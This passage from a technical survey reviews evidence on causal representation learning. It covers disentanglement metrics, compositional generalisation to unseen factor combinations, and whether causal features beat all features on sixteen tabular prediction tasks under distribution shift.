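Noise cannot be the main problem for the other two methods, because they did about as badly without it. The multiview results don't fit the theory's assumptions either. The method found the colours even though different lamp settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theory, and it missed the angles even though the assumption held for them. The researchers suggest, as a guess made after seeing the results, that colours are easy to find because an image already has separate red, green and blue channels.

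Training may also have gone wrong. A theorem of this kind concerns the best possible solution with unlimited data, which a real training run may never reach. Gamella and colleagues took reasonable precautions, using the original code where they could, consulting developers of two of the methods, and checking their pipeline on synthetic data like those in the original papers. They still could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data. Small details also mattered, since in early trials the contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the rules for the inputs did not average zero.

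### What a good score would mean

Even the MCC of 0.891 on simulated images does not show that each variable was recovered. Suppose two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, have equal variance, and the code consists of 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Both numbers are mixtures, but each has a correlation of 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 with its matching input, so the MCC is 0.894. A score of 0.891 could also come from four perfectly recovered variables and a fifth with a correlation of about 0.46. The difference between these cases would matter to an engineer, but the MCC does not distinguish them because it is an average.

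Correlated inputs make this worse. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the same mixed code scores 0.989. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved that the MCC of a mixed code can approach 1 as the factors become more correlated. They also tested common metrics on hand-built codes whose correct scores they knew, and every metric failed in at least one standard setting.

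MCC also gave a perfect score to a code that kept one factor and dropped the rest, because only matched pairs count towards the score. It gave 0.83 to pure noise when the code had half as many numbers as there were samples. The score for noise grows roughly as √(2 · ln m / n) for m numbers and n samples. With five numbers and 6,000 test images, as in the tunnel, the noise score is only about 0.02, so the contrastive method's 0.285 on real images was not pure chance. But some of that score may come from correlations among the inputs.

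R² was the most robust of the metrics, and it stayed near zero for noise. However, it measures only whether the information is present, not whether each variable has its own number in the code. A linear predictor can undo the rotation in the runway example, so the rotated code would get a perfect R² even though neither of its numbers is the offset or the yaw. DCI-D measures how far each number in the code is useful for predicting only one factor, but it can be too low or too high. It fell close to zero for mixed codes that had lost no information, and rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for another mixed code when Joshi and colleagues added more numbers to that code.

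In *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues suggest treating a learned code as a measurement of the causal variables. Engineers could then check the code like any other instrument, as in the simulator test suggested for the runway codes, but they would need the variables' true values.

### What labels can do

To check that the tunnel's images contain the necessary information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small ordinary network on 5,000 labelled images and tested it on 500 others. It recovered the five inputs with an R² of 0.976 on the data for the first two methods and 0.914 on the data for CITRIS. When they trained the multiview method's own camera encoder with labels, it recovered the polariser angles with an R² of 0.993. The encoder could therefore read the angles, but it had not learned to do so when trained without labels.

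They warn against comparing the labelled network with the other methods, because it was given the variables' true values during training. The comparison would be an unfair way to rank algorithms, but an engineer who wants named variables can use labels, and training with a few thousand of them recovered the variables when training on 60,000 unlabelled images had not. Labelling the tunnel images took no extra work, because the researchers set the inputs to carry out the interventions and so already knew the values. Labels are available in a flight simulator for the same reason.

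Methods without labels are more useful where people can cause a change but cannot measure the variable behind it. Ng and colleagues mention genetics, where researchers can reduce a gene's activity without fully controlling it. The labelled network's test images came from the same source as its training images, so its scores don't show how well it would work with a new camera or a combination of inputs it had never seen.

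No later method appears to have done better at recovering the tunnel's inputs without labels. Later papers that use the tunnel address different tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a light sensor's reading from the lamp settings, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) fits regressions to encodings of tunnel images produced by CLIP, an existing model.

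Progress has been greater on computer-generated images. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) used pairs of rendered scenes in which some factors were strongly but imperfectly related. The method recovered most of those factors, but this depended on a technical choice in the training objective.

Acartürk and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with a method trained on labels. They estimated six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images from two cameras, using interventions designed to satisfy all six of the usual assumptions. Their method was about as accurate as RoboPEPP, a supervised system, when RoboPEPP had labels for 5% of the data, or about 6,500 poses. Their method's typical errors ranged from 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. RoboPEPP's typical errors were between 2 and 6 degrees when it had labels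 for all the data.

The new method needed some labels after training because its code has no units. Acartürk and colleagues used 1,000 labelled samples to convert the code into angles. A fairer comparison is therefore with RoboPEPP given labels for 1% of the data, or about 1,300 poses. The new method was more accurate than this version on all six joints, but RoboPEPP with labels for 10% of the data was more accurate on every joint. So unlabelled images can be valuable when labels are scarce, at least in a simulation built to suit the method.

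Acartürk and colleagues then used continuous videos in which several joints moved at once, which is closer to ordinary use. They aimed only to gather the information about all six joints into one part of the code, and no longer tried to separate them. In one setting, that part predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when they trained the network only to redraw the images. But the angles may be mixed together in any reversible way within that part, and turning it into six named variables would again require labels.

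## Whether disentangled variables help on unseen combinations

A method that recovers a separate number for each factor in an image helps safety only if those numbers stay correct on new inputs. One common kind of new input is an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. For example, a network that has seen red cubes and blue balls may meet a blue cube. In principle, a disentangled code handles this easily, because one part already represents "blue" and another represents "cube". Designers can't collect every combination, because ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations.

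In most experiments, disentanglement has made little difference on unseen combinations. The main reason is that the encoder is itself a learned network and often encodes these combinations incorrectly.

### Missing combinations and missing values

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, used dSprites, a set of simple images that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They left different parts of it out of training:

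- One combination of all five factors, such as small ellipses in the bottom-right corner at certain rotations. With each factor's range split into three, this removes one group of images out of 243.
- Every image with a particular pair of values, such as squares in the right half of the picture. The model still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right. About a sixth of the images are missing, and the blue cube is a case of this kind.
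- Every image with a certain value, such as any shape at all in the right half. Handling these images is called extrapolation. A disentangled code offers no obvious help with it, because no part of the code has learned the missing values.

The models were variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a few numbers and redraw it from them. Their codes varied widely in how disentangled they were. All the models could redraw the single missing combination, but none could redraw the missing pairs or extrapolate. The same happened on 3DShapes, a set of rendered objects in a coloured room. When the correct output was a square on the right, the less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training. The second error is arguably worse for a safety system because the output looks normal.

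Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true values of all the factors, but it still could not draw the missing pairs. Perfect variables are therefore not enough if the network that uses them has to learn something complicated. Most safety systems, however, do the reverse of drawing and read a few values from an image.

### The encoder as the weak point

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested that direction in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, using 17 methods to train more than 2,000 models to read the factors from images. The hardest dataset was MPI3D, which has about a million photographs of objects on a robot arm. For the test of new combinations, every training photograph had the arm in the first 6 of its 40 positions on at least one of two axes. In the test photographs, the arm was past the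 sixth position on both axes. This was a severe test because the models had seen every position on each axis but only 28% of the pairs.

The table gives R² on the photographs. A negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | Random split | New combinations | Values between trained ones | Values beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, encoder trained without labels | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
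| PCL, encoder trained on related pairs | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary convolutional network, trained with labels | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet, trained with labels | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on other images | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Methods designed for disentanglement did worse than ordinary networks trained with labels, and no method scored above 0.49 on new combinations. Among the disentanglement methods, more disentangled codes tended to go with better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63 across datasets and splits. So disentanglement may help a little, but much less than labels do.

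To find out which stage was failing, Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder's code with the true factors and fed them to the small network that normally reads the code. The network scored above 0.99 on every split. The test was easy, since the network only had to copy its inputs, but the result leaves the encoder as the source of the errors.

A code can look perfectly disentangled in training and still fail in this way. Let a be an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline and b its yaw, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning on the centreline or parallel to it. Pilots steer back towards the centreline, so suppose that no training image shows an aircraft to the right of it and also pointing right. An encoder could learn

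z₁ = a and z₂ = b − 2 · max(0, a − 0.5) · max(0, b − 0.5).

In every training image at least one of the max terms is zero, so z₁ is exactly the offset, z₂ is exactly the yaw, and a measure of disentanglement would not reveal a fault. If the aircraft is 8 metres to the right and pointing 12 degrees further right, a and b are both 0.9. The encoder then gives z₂ = 0.9 − 2 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.58, which is a yaw of 2.4 degrees instead of 12. Nothing after the encoder can correct this, because 2.4 degrees is an ordinary yaw. The identifiability theorems do not rule out such an encoder, because their guarantees cover only the training distribution, as Schott and colleagues note.

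Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, observed this failure directly in models whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95. On dSprites and 3DShapes, the encoder shifted images of missing pairs towards combinations from the training set. The shifts were smaller on MPI3D, but the codes for unseen combinations still varied more. Training the encoder on the true factor values gave a very similar pattern, so the problem does not come from a lack of labels.

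The same models succeeded when the factors in an unseen combination affected separate parts of the picture, such as floor colour and wall colour, because an encoder can read each colour from its own region. This probably explains why 16 of the 17 methods tested by Schott and colleagues scored above 0.93 on new combinations in 3DShapes, where the floor and walls stay in much the same place. Shape and rotation are harder because they determine the same pixels. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) adds that a model could handle new rotations when they rearranged a shape's familiar local features, but not when they created new features.

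The runway is one of the hard cases. Offset and yaw both move its edges in the image, so an encoder cannot read them from separate regions. Designers who use a simulator can at least fill in the missing combinations by drawing each variable independently, as in Valentin's recipe.

Schott and colleagues found that outside the training range, the models' predictions moved towards the training average. A network trained on offsets up to 10 metres might therefore estimate a 14-metre offset as 9, understating the danger just when the aircraft had left its operating range. But when only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models usually still predicted the others well.

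### From a simulated robot to a real camera

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, separated the two stages more cleanly. They rendered a million images of a robot finger and a coloured cube, varying seven factors, and trained 1,080 autoencoders on them. They trained predictors to estimate the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from each autoencoder's code, and tested the predictors on cubes of a different colour.

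In one set of tests, the encoder had been trained on all the colours but the predictor had not. For example, a predictor might be trained only on red cubes and then tested on seven other colours. More disentangled codes led to smaller errors, and the best codes gave very low errors. The benefit was large for predictors built from decision trees, which split on one number at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can separate variables that are mixed together in the code.

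The benefit shrank when the encoder had not seen the colours either. On 1,809 photographs of the real robot, disentanglement had at most a minor effect, and adding random noise to the encoder's training images helped considerably more. With noise, models that had never seen a photograph located the cube to within 5% of its range on each axis, on average. For moving a system from simulation to a real camera, these results favour working on the encoder's training images before the structure of the code.

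The most disentangled encoders in this study were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor. Recordings of ordinary operation seldom come in such pairs, and their factors are often correlated. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models for *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020). They found that existing methods, which look for a code with independent parts, left correlated factors mixed together, like the dogs and the grass in the earlier example. A few labels were enough to realign the code after training.

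Testing a representation directly may be a better guide to how well it supports robot control than looking at its structure. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) includes a study by Träuble and colleagues that used 240 representations and more than 10,000 control policies. Many of the policies worked well under realistic shifts, including the move from simulation to a real robot. A representation's performance on a simple prediction task under the same kind of shift reliably predicted whether it would lead to good control.

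*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* reports a more direct success. A robot arm that had learned to push in simulation pushed a puck to its goal in 23 of 30 real trials. The 2023 paper attributes this to separating the scene's representation from its control. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The researchers also trained the encoder on 500 real images, so the camera was not new to it. Dittadi and colleagues found that disentanglement helps when the encoder's inputs are familiar in this way.

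### Object-centred models and pretrained encoders

Much of the newer work replaces the single code with a set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object in the scene. In a scene with a cube and a ball, slots keep the cube's features apart from the ball's, but they do not separate colour from shape within the cube, so they are a weaker structure than a disentangled code.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots with the original outputs of two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. They rendered scenes of three to six objects and trained networks to answer questions about them. A fifth of the possible objects never appeared in training, although each of their properties did. One of their three visual worlds has 192 objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. The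 table gives accuracy on that world's unseen objects for models based on DINOv2.

| Share of possible objects in training | Small question-answering network: original / slots | Larger network: original / slots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% / 76.5% | 85.4% / 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% / 71.1% | 70.3% / 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% / 55.6% | 55.4% / 55.5% |

Slots helped most when the question-answering network was small. With the larger network, the original encoder did better than slots when training covered 80% of the objects, and almost equally well when training covered 20%. The variety of the training objects mattered far more than the encoder or the size of the network. Nearly all the models did at least as well with 16,384 images drawn from 80% of the objects as with 40,000 drawn from 40%.

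In another of the three worlds, which has many more factors, unseen combinations were no harder than familiar ones until the researchers trained on 10% or fewer of the possible objects. Pretrained encoders can therefore handle many missing combinations in some settings, though Kapl and colleagues suggest this is because many of that world's factors hardly matter for answering the questions.

They also trained a question-answering network on the true properties of every object, with no image encoder. On unseen objects it was almost 100% accurate after training on 80% of the objects, but struggled to reach 80% after training on 20%. The question-answering network is therefore a weak point as well as the encoder. Schott and colleagues found no such loss because their network only had to copy the factors, whereas answering questions about several objects takes reasoning that a network can overfit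 to the training examples. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to a network's later layers, which usually mix the values again and memorize the training combinations, even when the network starts from fully disentangled values.

This is a good argument for making the stage after the variables simple, or for not learning it at all. For example, the perspective geometry in the runway-corner system cannot memorize combinations of corners, but it does not improve the network that finds the corners.

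Slots did reduce the amount of data needed. The small question-answering network was more accurate with slots than with the original encoder's output at every size of training set. Van Steenkiste and colleagues reported in 2019 that disentangled codes also helped with abstract visual reasoning, where a model has to work out the rule behind a pattern of pictures. Montero and colleagues point out that this gain was mainly in learning from fewer examples rather than in handling new kinds of example. Needing fewer examples can still matter for safety if labels are expensive, because the money saved can pay for more varied training images.

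Newer work has not settled how much disentanglement itself contributes to generalization to new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still describes the relationship as unclear and treats interacting factors as the hard case.

### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

An ordinary language model has no slots or named variables, but its internal representations of two concepts can be more or less separate. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this separation predicts which combinations of concepts the model will get wrong. The Kempner Institute at Harvard presented the work in November 2026.

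A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Lu and colleagues argue that when two features with similar directions are active together, the model has trouble telling how much of each is present. For a set S of relevant features with directions a, they define compositional interference as

CI = max over i of (1/|S|) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i.

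With two features, this quantity is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when the directions coincide. Researchers can calculate it from examples of each concept alone, without running the model on the combination.

Lu and colleagues first trained small models on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands in SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". The models made more errors on commands with higher interference, and neither the length of a command nor how often its words occurred together explained this.

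They then tested existing language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only the questions for which the model could answer each step separately, so that any error came from combining the steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, they grouped the questions by interference and found a correlation of −0.855 between a group's interference and its accuracy. Averaging within groups hides much of the variation between questions, so interference would be a less reliable predictor of accuracy on a single question. Two larger models gave similar results.

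The same measure, applied to the angle between an English fact and the directions typical of another language, also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. The prediction failed only for Chinese questions put to Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model's bilingual training may have let it represent facts directly in Chinese, without combining an English fact with the directions for Chinese.

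Overlap between concepts therefore predicts failure in ordinary models well enough to help engineers decide which combinations to test first. It is less certain that the overlap causes the failures. A language model might represent two concepts poorly and combine them badly because they rarely appeared together in its training data, in which case reducing the overlap would not fix the problem.

The result also does not depend on named variables. Each number in the rotated runway code mixes offset and yaw, but the code still represents the two quantities in directions at right angles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise treats right angles between factors as the requirement for image models. A model could therefore combine offset and yaw correctly even if an engineer could not read either one from any single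 number.

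## Causal features against all features on sixteen prediction tasks

In most of the experiments so far, a network had to find the variables in an image before it could use them. A table of census answers or patient records already has named columns, such as age and education. Tables therefore allow a more direct test of the stability claim, that the relation between the variables and the output holds when conditions change. If the claim is true, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy in a new region or patient group than a model that uses every column.

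Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models that used only causal features with models that used all features on sixteen prediction tasks. Within the margin of error, the models that used all features were the most accurate on every task, both in the groups they were trained on and in new ones.

### Sorting the columns

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The datasets range from about 8,000 observations to almost 6 million. Each task trains models on some groups and tests them on a group left out of training.

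| Task | Training group | New group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Earns $56,000 or more | Eight US census divisions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voted for president | Rest of the US | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Dies in hospital | Intensive-care patients without Medicare | Patients with Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

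Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set adds features that only plausibly affect the outcome, and features that the outcome may also affect. Obesity makes diabetes more likely, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Some of the remaining features are effects of the outcome, such as heart disease, which diabetes can cause. Others have no clear causal link to the outcome, such as the survey year in the income task.

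On each set of features, the researchers trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to resist distribution shift. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training group. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

### Accuracy in familiar and new groups

The arguably causal features came second and the causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models that used only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

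The size of the gap varied widely across tasks. In New England, accuracy on the income task ranged from roughly 60% for always giving the more common answer to roughly 80% with every feature. On diabetes, every model scored between about 82% and 84% in the new group, and so did the constant guess. On hospital deaths, the range was about 87% to 89%. Plain accuracy separates models poorly when most people don't have diabetes and most patients survive, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, and reached the same conclusion. But the diabetes task is weak evidence either way, because balanced accuracy stayed below 60% for every set of features and guessing scores 50%.

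Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, give more exact percentages for the same three selections of features.

| Method | Familiar group: causal / arguably causal / all | New group: causal / arguably causal / all |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2 / 84.8 / 85.2 | 69.9 / 76.7 / 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5 / 81.9 / 83.6 | 69.7 / 73.8 / 73.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.9 / 68.2 / 71.2 | 61.2 / 63.0 / 64.9 |

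With boosted trees, accuracy fell by 11.3 points in the move to a new group when the model used the causal features and by 8.2 when it used all features, the reverse of what the stability claim predicts. The ordinary network did slightly better in the new group with the arguably causal features than with all features, so the advantage of the full set depends somewhat on the method. Nastl and Hardt compared the best models for each set.

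The drop in accuracy was also significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven of the sixteen tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting hospital deaths, where the models achieved it by predicting the more common outcome. A model that predicts survival for every patient has very stable accuracy but is of no use to doctors.

Five of the tasks include features that are effects of the outcome. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the familiar group, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new group on all five tasks.

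### Checks on the sorting

Sorting features by hand can lead to mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to test whether a few misplaced features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets on each of fourteen tasks. No subset clearly beat the full set, except on the ASSISTments task.

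The exception is the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools improved when the researchers removed the column for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs a lot between the training schools and the new ones. But the skill is among the clearest causes in the study, so this result doesn't support the case for causal features.

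Algorithms for discovering causes from data could not replace sorting features by hand. The best known, the PC algorithm, identified causes on only four of fourteen tasks. It listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although this is more plausibly an effect. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 people, another algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

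### A cause and a symptom

This example shows how a model can gain accuracy from a feature that the causal argument would exclude. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Exposure to a chemical causes the disease and agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. The disease causes a rash, which agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the training data. Among patients with the same diagnosis, exposure and rash are independent.

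The best model multiplies the odds from the two features. Exposure gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1, and the rash gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. When the two conflict, the combined odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 in favour of the rash. The model's prediction therefore always matches the rash, and its accuracy is the rate at which the rash agrees with the diagnosis.

In training, the model with both features is right 95% of the time, while a model that uses only exposure is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital where the rash agrees with the disease only 85% of the time, the relation between symptom and disease has clearly shifted, but the model with both features is still ahead by 5 points. It falls behind only when agreement drops below 80%. At 50% agreement it does no better than chance, while the exposure model is still right 80% of the time.

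The model is also overconfident if the rash has become uninformative. When exposure and rash agree, it predicts odds of 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%, but the true probability is 80%.

The better model depends on whether the designers care about average or worst-case accuracy. Suppose the rash is uninformative at a share p of hospitals and works as it did in training at the rest. The model with both features then has an average accuracy of 95 − 45p percent, which stays above 80% until p reaches one third. A regulator who wants at least 75% accuracy at every hospital would choose the exposure model even if p were 1%.

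The sixteen tasks are evidence about typical shifts, but a rare shift can be the one that matters for safety. Causal features did worse than all features on every task. Even if the tasks were a random sample of the shifts a model might encounter, which they are not, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with causal features doing better on about one shift in six.

Researchers can build a test that favors causal methods by making the shift between training and test data severe enough. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) includes one such synthetic task. Apart from some added label noise, one attribute matches the label 90% of the time in one training set and 100% in the other, but never in the test set. A model that relied on this attribute would get almost every test example wrong.

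### What the causal guarantee covers

The theory behind causal features concerns the worst case. Let Q stand for any distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to whatever values they like. The causal coefficients are then the ones that make the largest possible expected loss as small as it can be:

θ_causal = argmin over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L(Y, f_θ(X))].

In the example, suppose someone ends all exposure to the chemical and gives everyone a similar rash by other means. Only 20% of people now have the disease, but the model with both features diagnoses it in everyone, so it is right 20% of the time. The exposure model is right 80% of the time. No change to the two features can push its accuracy below 80%, as long as exposure has the same effect as before.

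The guarantee holds only if the table contains every direct cause of the outcome and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, so that only the features change. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that tables like theirs meet these conditions.

Supporters of causal models can fairly object that the causal sets were incomplete. Age, sex, race and place of birth are not the only causes of a person's income. A partial list of causes predicts poorly and loses the guarantee. If an outcome is the sum of two causes and the model includes only one, its error grows without limit as the other shifts. The objection is weaker against the arguably causal sets, which were much larger and still did not outperform the full set. On fifteen tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set. Even where the objection holds, a designer can only use the columns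 that exist.

Hidden causes also help explain why non-causal columns are useful. Suppose a strong local economy gives more people full-time work and raises their pay, so that 60% of full-time workers earn above the threshold in strong areas and 40% in weak ones. If three quarters of the full-time workers in the training data live in strong areas, a model learns a figure of 55%. In a region where only a quarter do, the right figure is 45%, even though full-time work still causes income there. The survey year doesn't cause anyone's income, but it carries information about the state of the economy, and Nastl and Hardt found that removing it from the income task significantly lowered accuracy in New England.

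*When Shift Happens* (2025), the paper Reddy and colleagues were presenting, makes this argument in general. Its theory covers hidden variables that influence both the features and the outcome, and whose distribution changes between groups. The paper proves that a model must then learn relations specific to each group and cannot rely only on those that all groups share. Columns that stand in for the hidden variable reduce the damage from this shift. Naming a true cause is therefore not enough for stability, because its relation to the outcome can change whenever an unnamed variable changes.

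### Mild shifts and severe ones

The shifts in the sixteen tasks may also have been too mild to give causal features an advantage, and Nastl and Hardt offer a similar explanation. If two groups differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best rule for one group is also the best rule for the other, and a good model that uses all the features will come close to it.

They also simulated shifts of increasing strength in artificial data with known causes. Using all features was best in almost every case. The causal features did better only when a strong shift changed the effects of the outcome and nothing else.

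Strong shifts of that kind occur, especially when people react to a model. The loan applicants in the earlier example change a non-causal feature when they move to a richer neighbourhood to improve their credit score. None of the sixteen tasks involves people trying to change their own prediction.

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases that may favour causal methods. In one, which used data from 78 US hospitals, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely recover at home would endanger patients with asthma. Dropping the non-causal columns would not solve the problem, since asthma does affect the outcome through the treatment, so the designers have to know about the treatment. Readable variables help because a doctor who sees asthma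 listed as a protective factor will know that something is wrong.

In the other case, a hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008, and models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. The models stayed surprisingly accurate when researchers first grouped the raw entries into expert-defined clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one variable. This supports semantic variables more strongly than causal ones, because the grouping works by keeping each variable's meaning fixed while the software changes.

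In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. For each of six outcomes, an algorithm selected about half of the 39 variables as direct causes. The resulting model performed better on the older patients than the other methods they tried. But the variables selected for acute kidney injury include creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose the condition. Creatinine is a sign of kidney damage, like the rash in the example. The algorithm may have found features that are stable across age groups, whether or not they are causes.

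### When a few new labels are available

Sometimes the people who deploy a model can label a few examples from the new group. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues worked out when causal knowledge helps in that situation, in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

The running example is a causal graph for skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. A model trained on one population will be used on another with different skin tones, which alters how the first symptom appears. Nobody knows whether the second symptom changes too. The two causes alone are a safe set of features, and adding the second symptom may also be safe.

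In the researchers' numerical example, the outcome equals the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom equals the outcome plus its own noise. Every noise term has a variance of 1, so each symptom is as reliable an estimate of the outcome as the sum of the causes. The best prediction is the average of these three estimates. Now suppose the first symptom shifts by t in the new population and the second doesn't shift.

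| Features used | Mean squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the steady symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The last term arises because a shift of t in one of the three estimates moves their average by t/3. Using everything is best until t reaches √1.5, or about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. Beyond that, using the causes and the steady symptom is best. The causes alone are never the best choice, and they beat the full set only when t exceeds about 2.4. Designers who used only the causes would therefore have twice the error of those who also used the steady symptom, but knowing that this symptom is safe to use requires knowledge of the shift as well as the disease.

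The main theorem concerns how many labelled examples are needed to choose between two candidate models. Let Δ be the difference between their errors in the new population. For linear models with ample training data, Kostin and colleagues prove that about 1/Δ new examples are enough to match the better candidate, provided that it is close to the best linear model. They also prove that this number can't be much reduced, because with far fewer examples any method will sometimes have additional error proportional to Δ. For M candidates, their method needs about log(M)/Δ examples.

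With t = 3 in the skin-cancer model, the error is 1.33 using all four features and 0.5 using the steady set, so Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is about 1. With t = 1, all four features do slightly better than the steady set. Δ is only 0.056, so 1/Δ is 18. The theorem gives the number of examples needed only up to a constant factor, and it also requires a minimum number that grows with the number of features. But the pattern is intuitive, because a large shift makes the bad candidate obvious after a few examples.

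The method behind the theorem starts by training a model on the new examples alone. It discards every candidate that is clearly incompatible with that model, combines the rest, discards those that are far from the combination, and repeats. If no candidate survives the first round of discarding, the method returns the model trained on the new examples. This protects the designers if their causal knowledge is wrong.

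Kostin and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge is particularly useful under large shifts, where a model that uses all the features can be arbitrarily bad. In their simulations, the benefit seems narrower once some new labels are available. When the shift was large, the method reached the same error of 1/2 even if its candidates were all possible subsets of features, which takes no causal knowledge. Causal knowledge made the most difference for medium shifts with only four labelled examples, where the error rose above that of the steady set and tended to rise further with a longer list of candidates. The results improved markedly with eight examples.

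In practice, the knowledge may be missing altogether. For a test on gene activity, the researchers looked for sets of genes whose relation to a target gene stayed the same across experiments. They found none, so they used all 512 possible subsets instead.

### Invariant risk minimization

Other researchers have tried to learn stable features automatically. The best-known attempt is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It takes data from several training domains and learns a representation φ for which one classifier w is the best choice in every domain at once:

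minimize Σ R_e(w∘φ) over the domains e, where w must also minimize R_e(w∘φ) in each domain separately.

R_e is the average loss in domain e. If the rash matches the diagnosis 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at another, its best weight differs between the two, so IRM should learn to leave the rash out.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and similar methods on images in 2020 and found that none consistently beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues found much the same on tables in 2023. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons, that the training domains often do not show which features are stable and that even the right features may predict the outcome poorly.

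### Robust agents and causal models

A theorem in Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) seems to favour causal features. It concerns an agent that can adjust its decisions to each of many different shifts. The agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If its regret stays below some bound across a large enough set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The approximation becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

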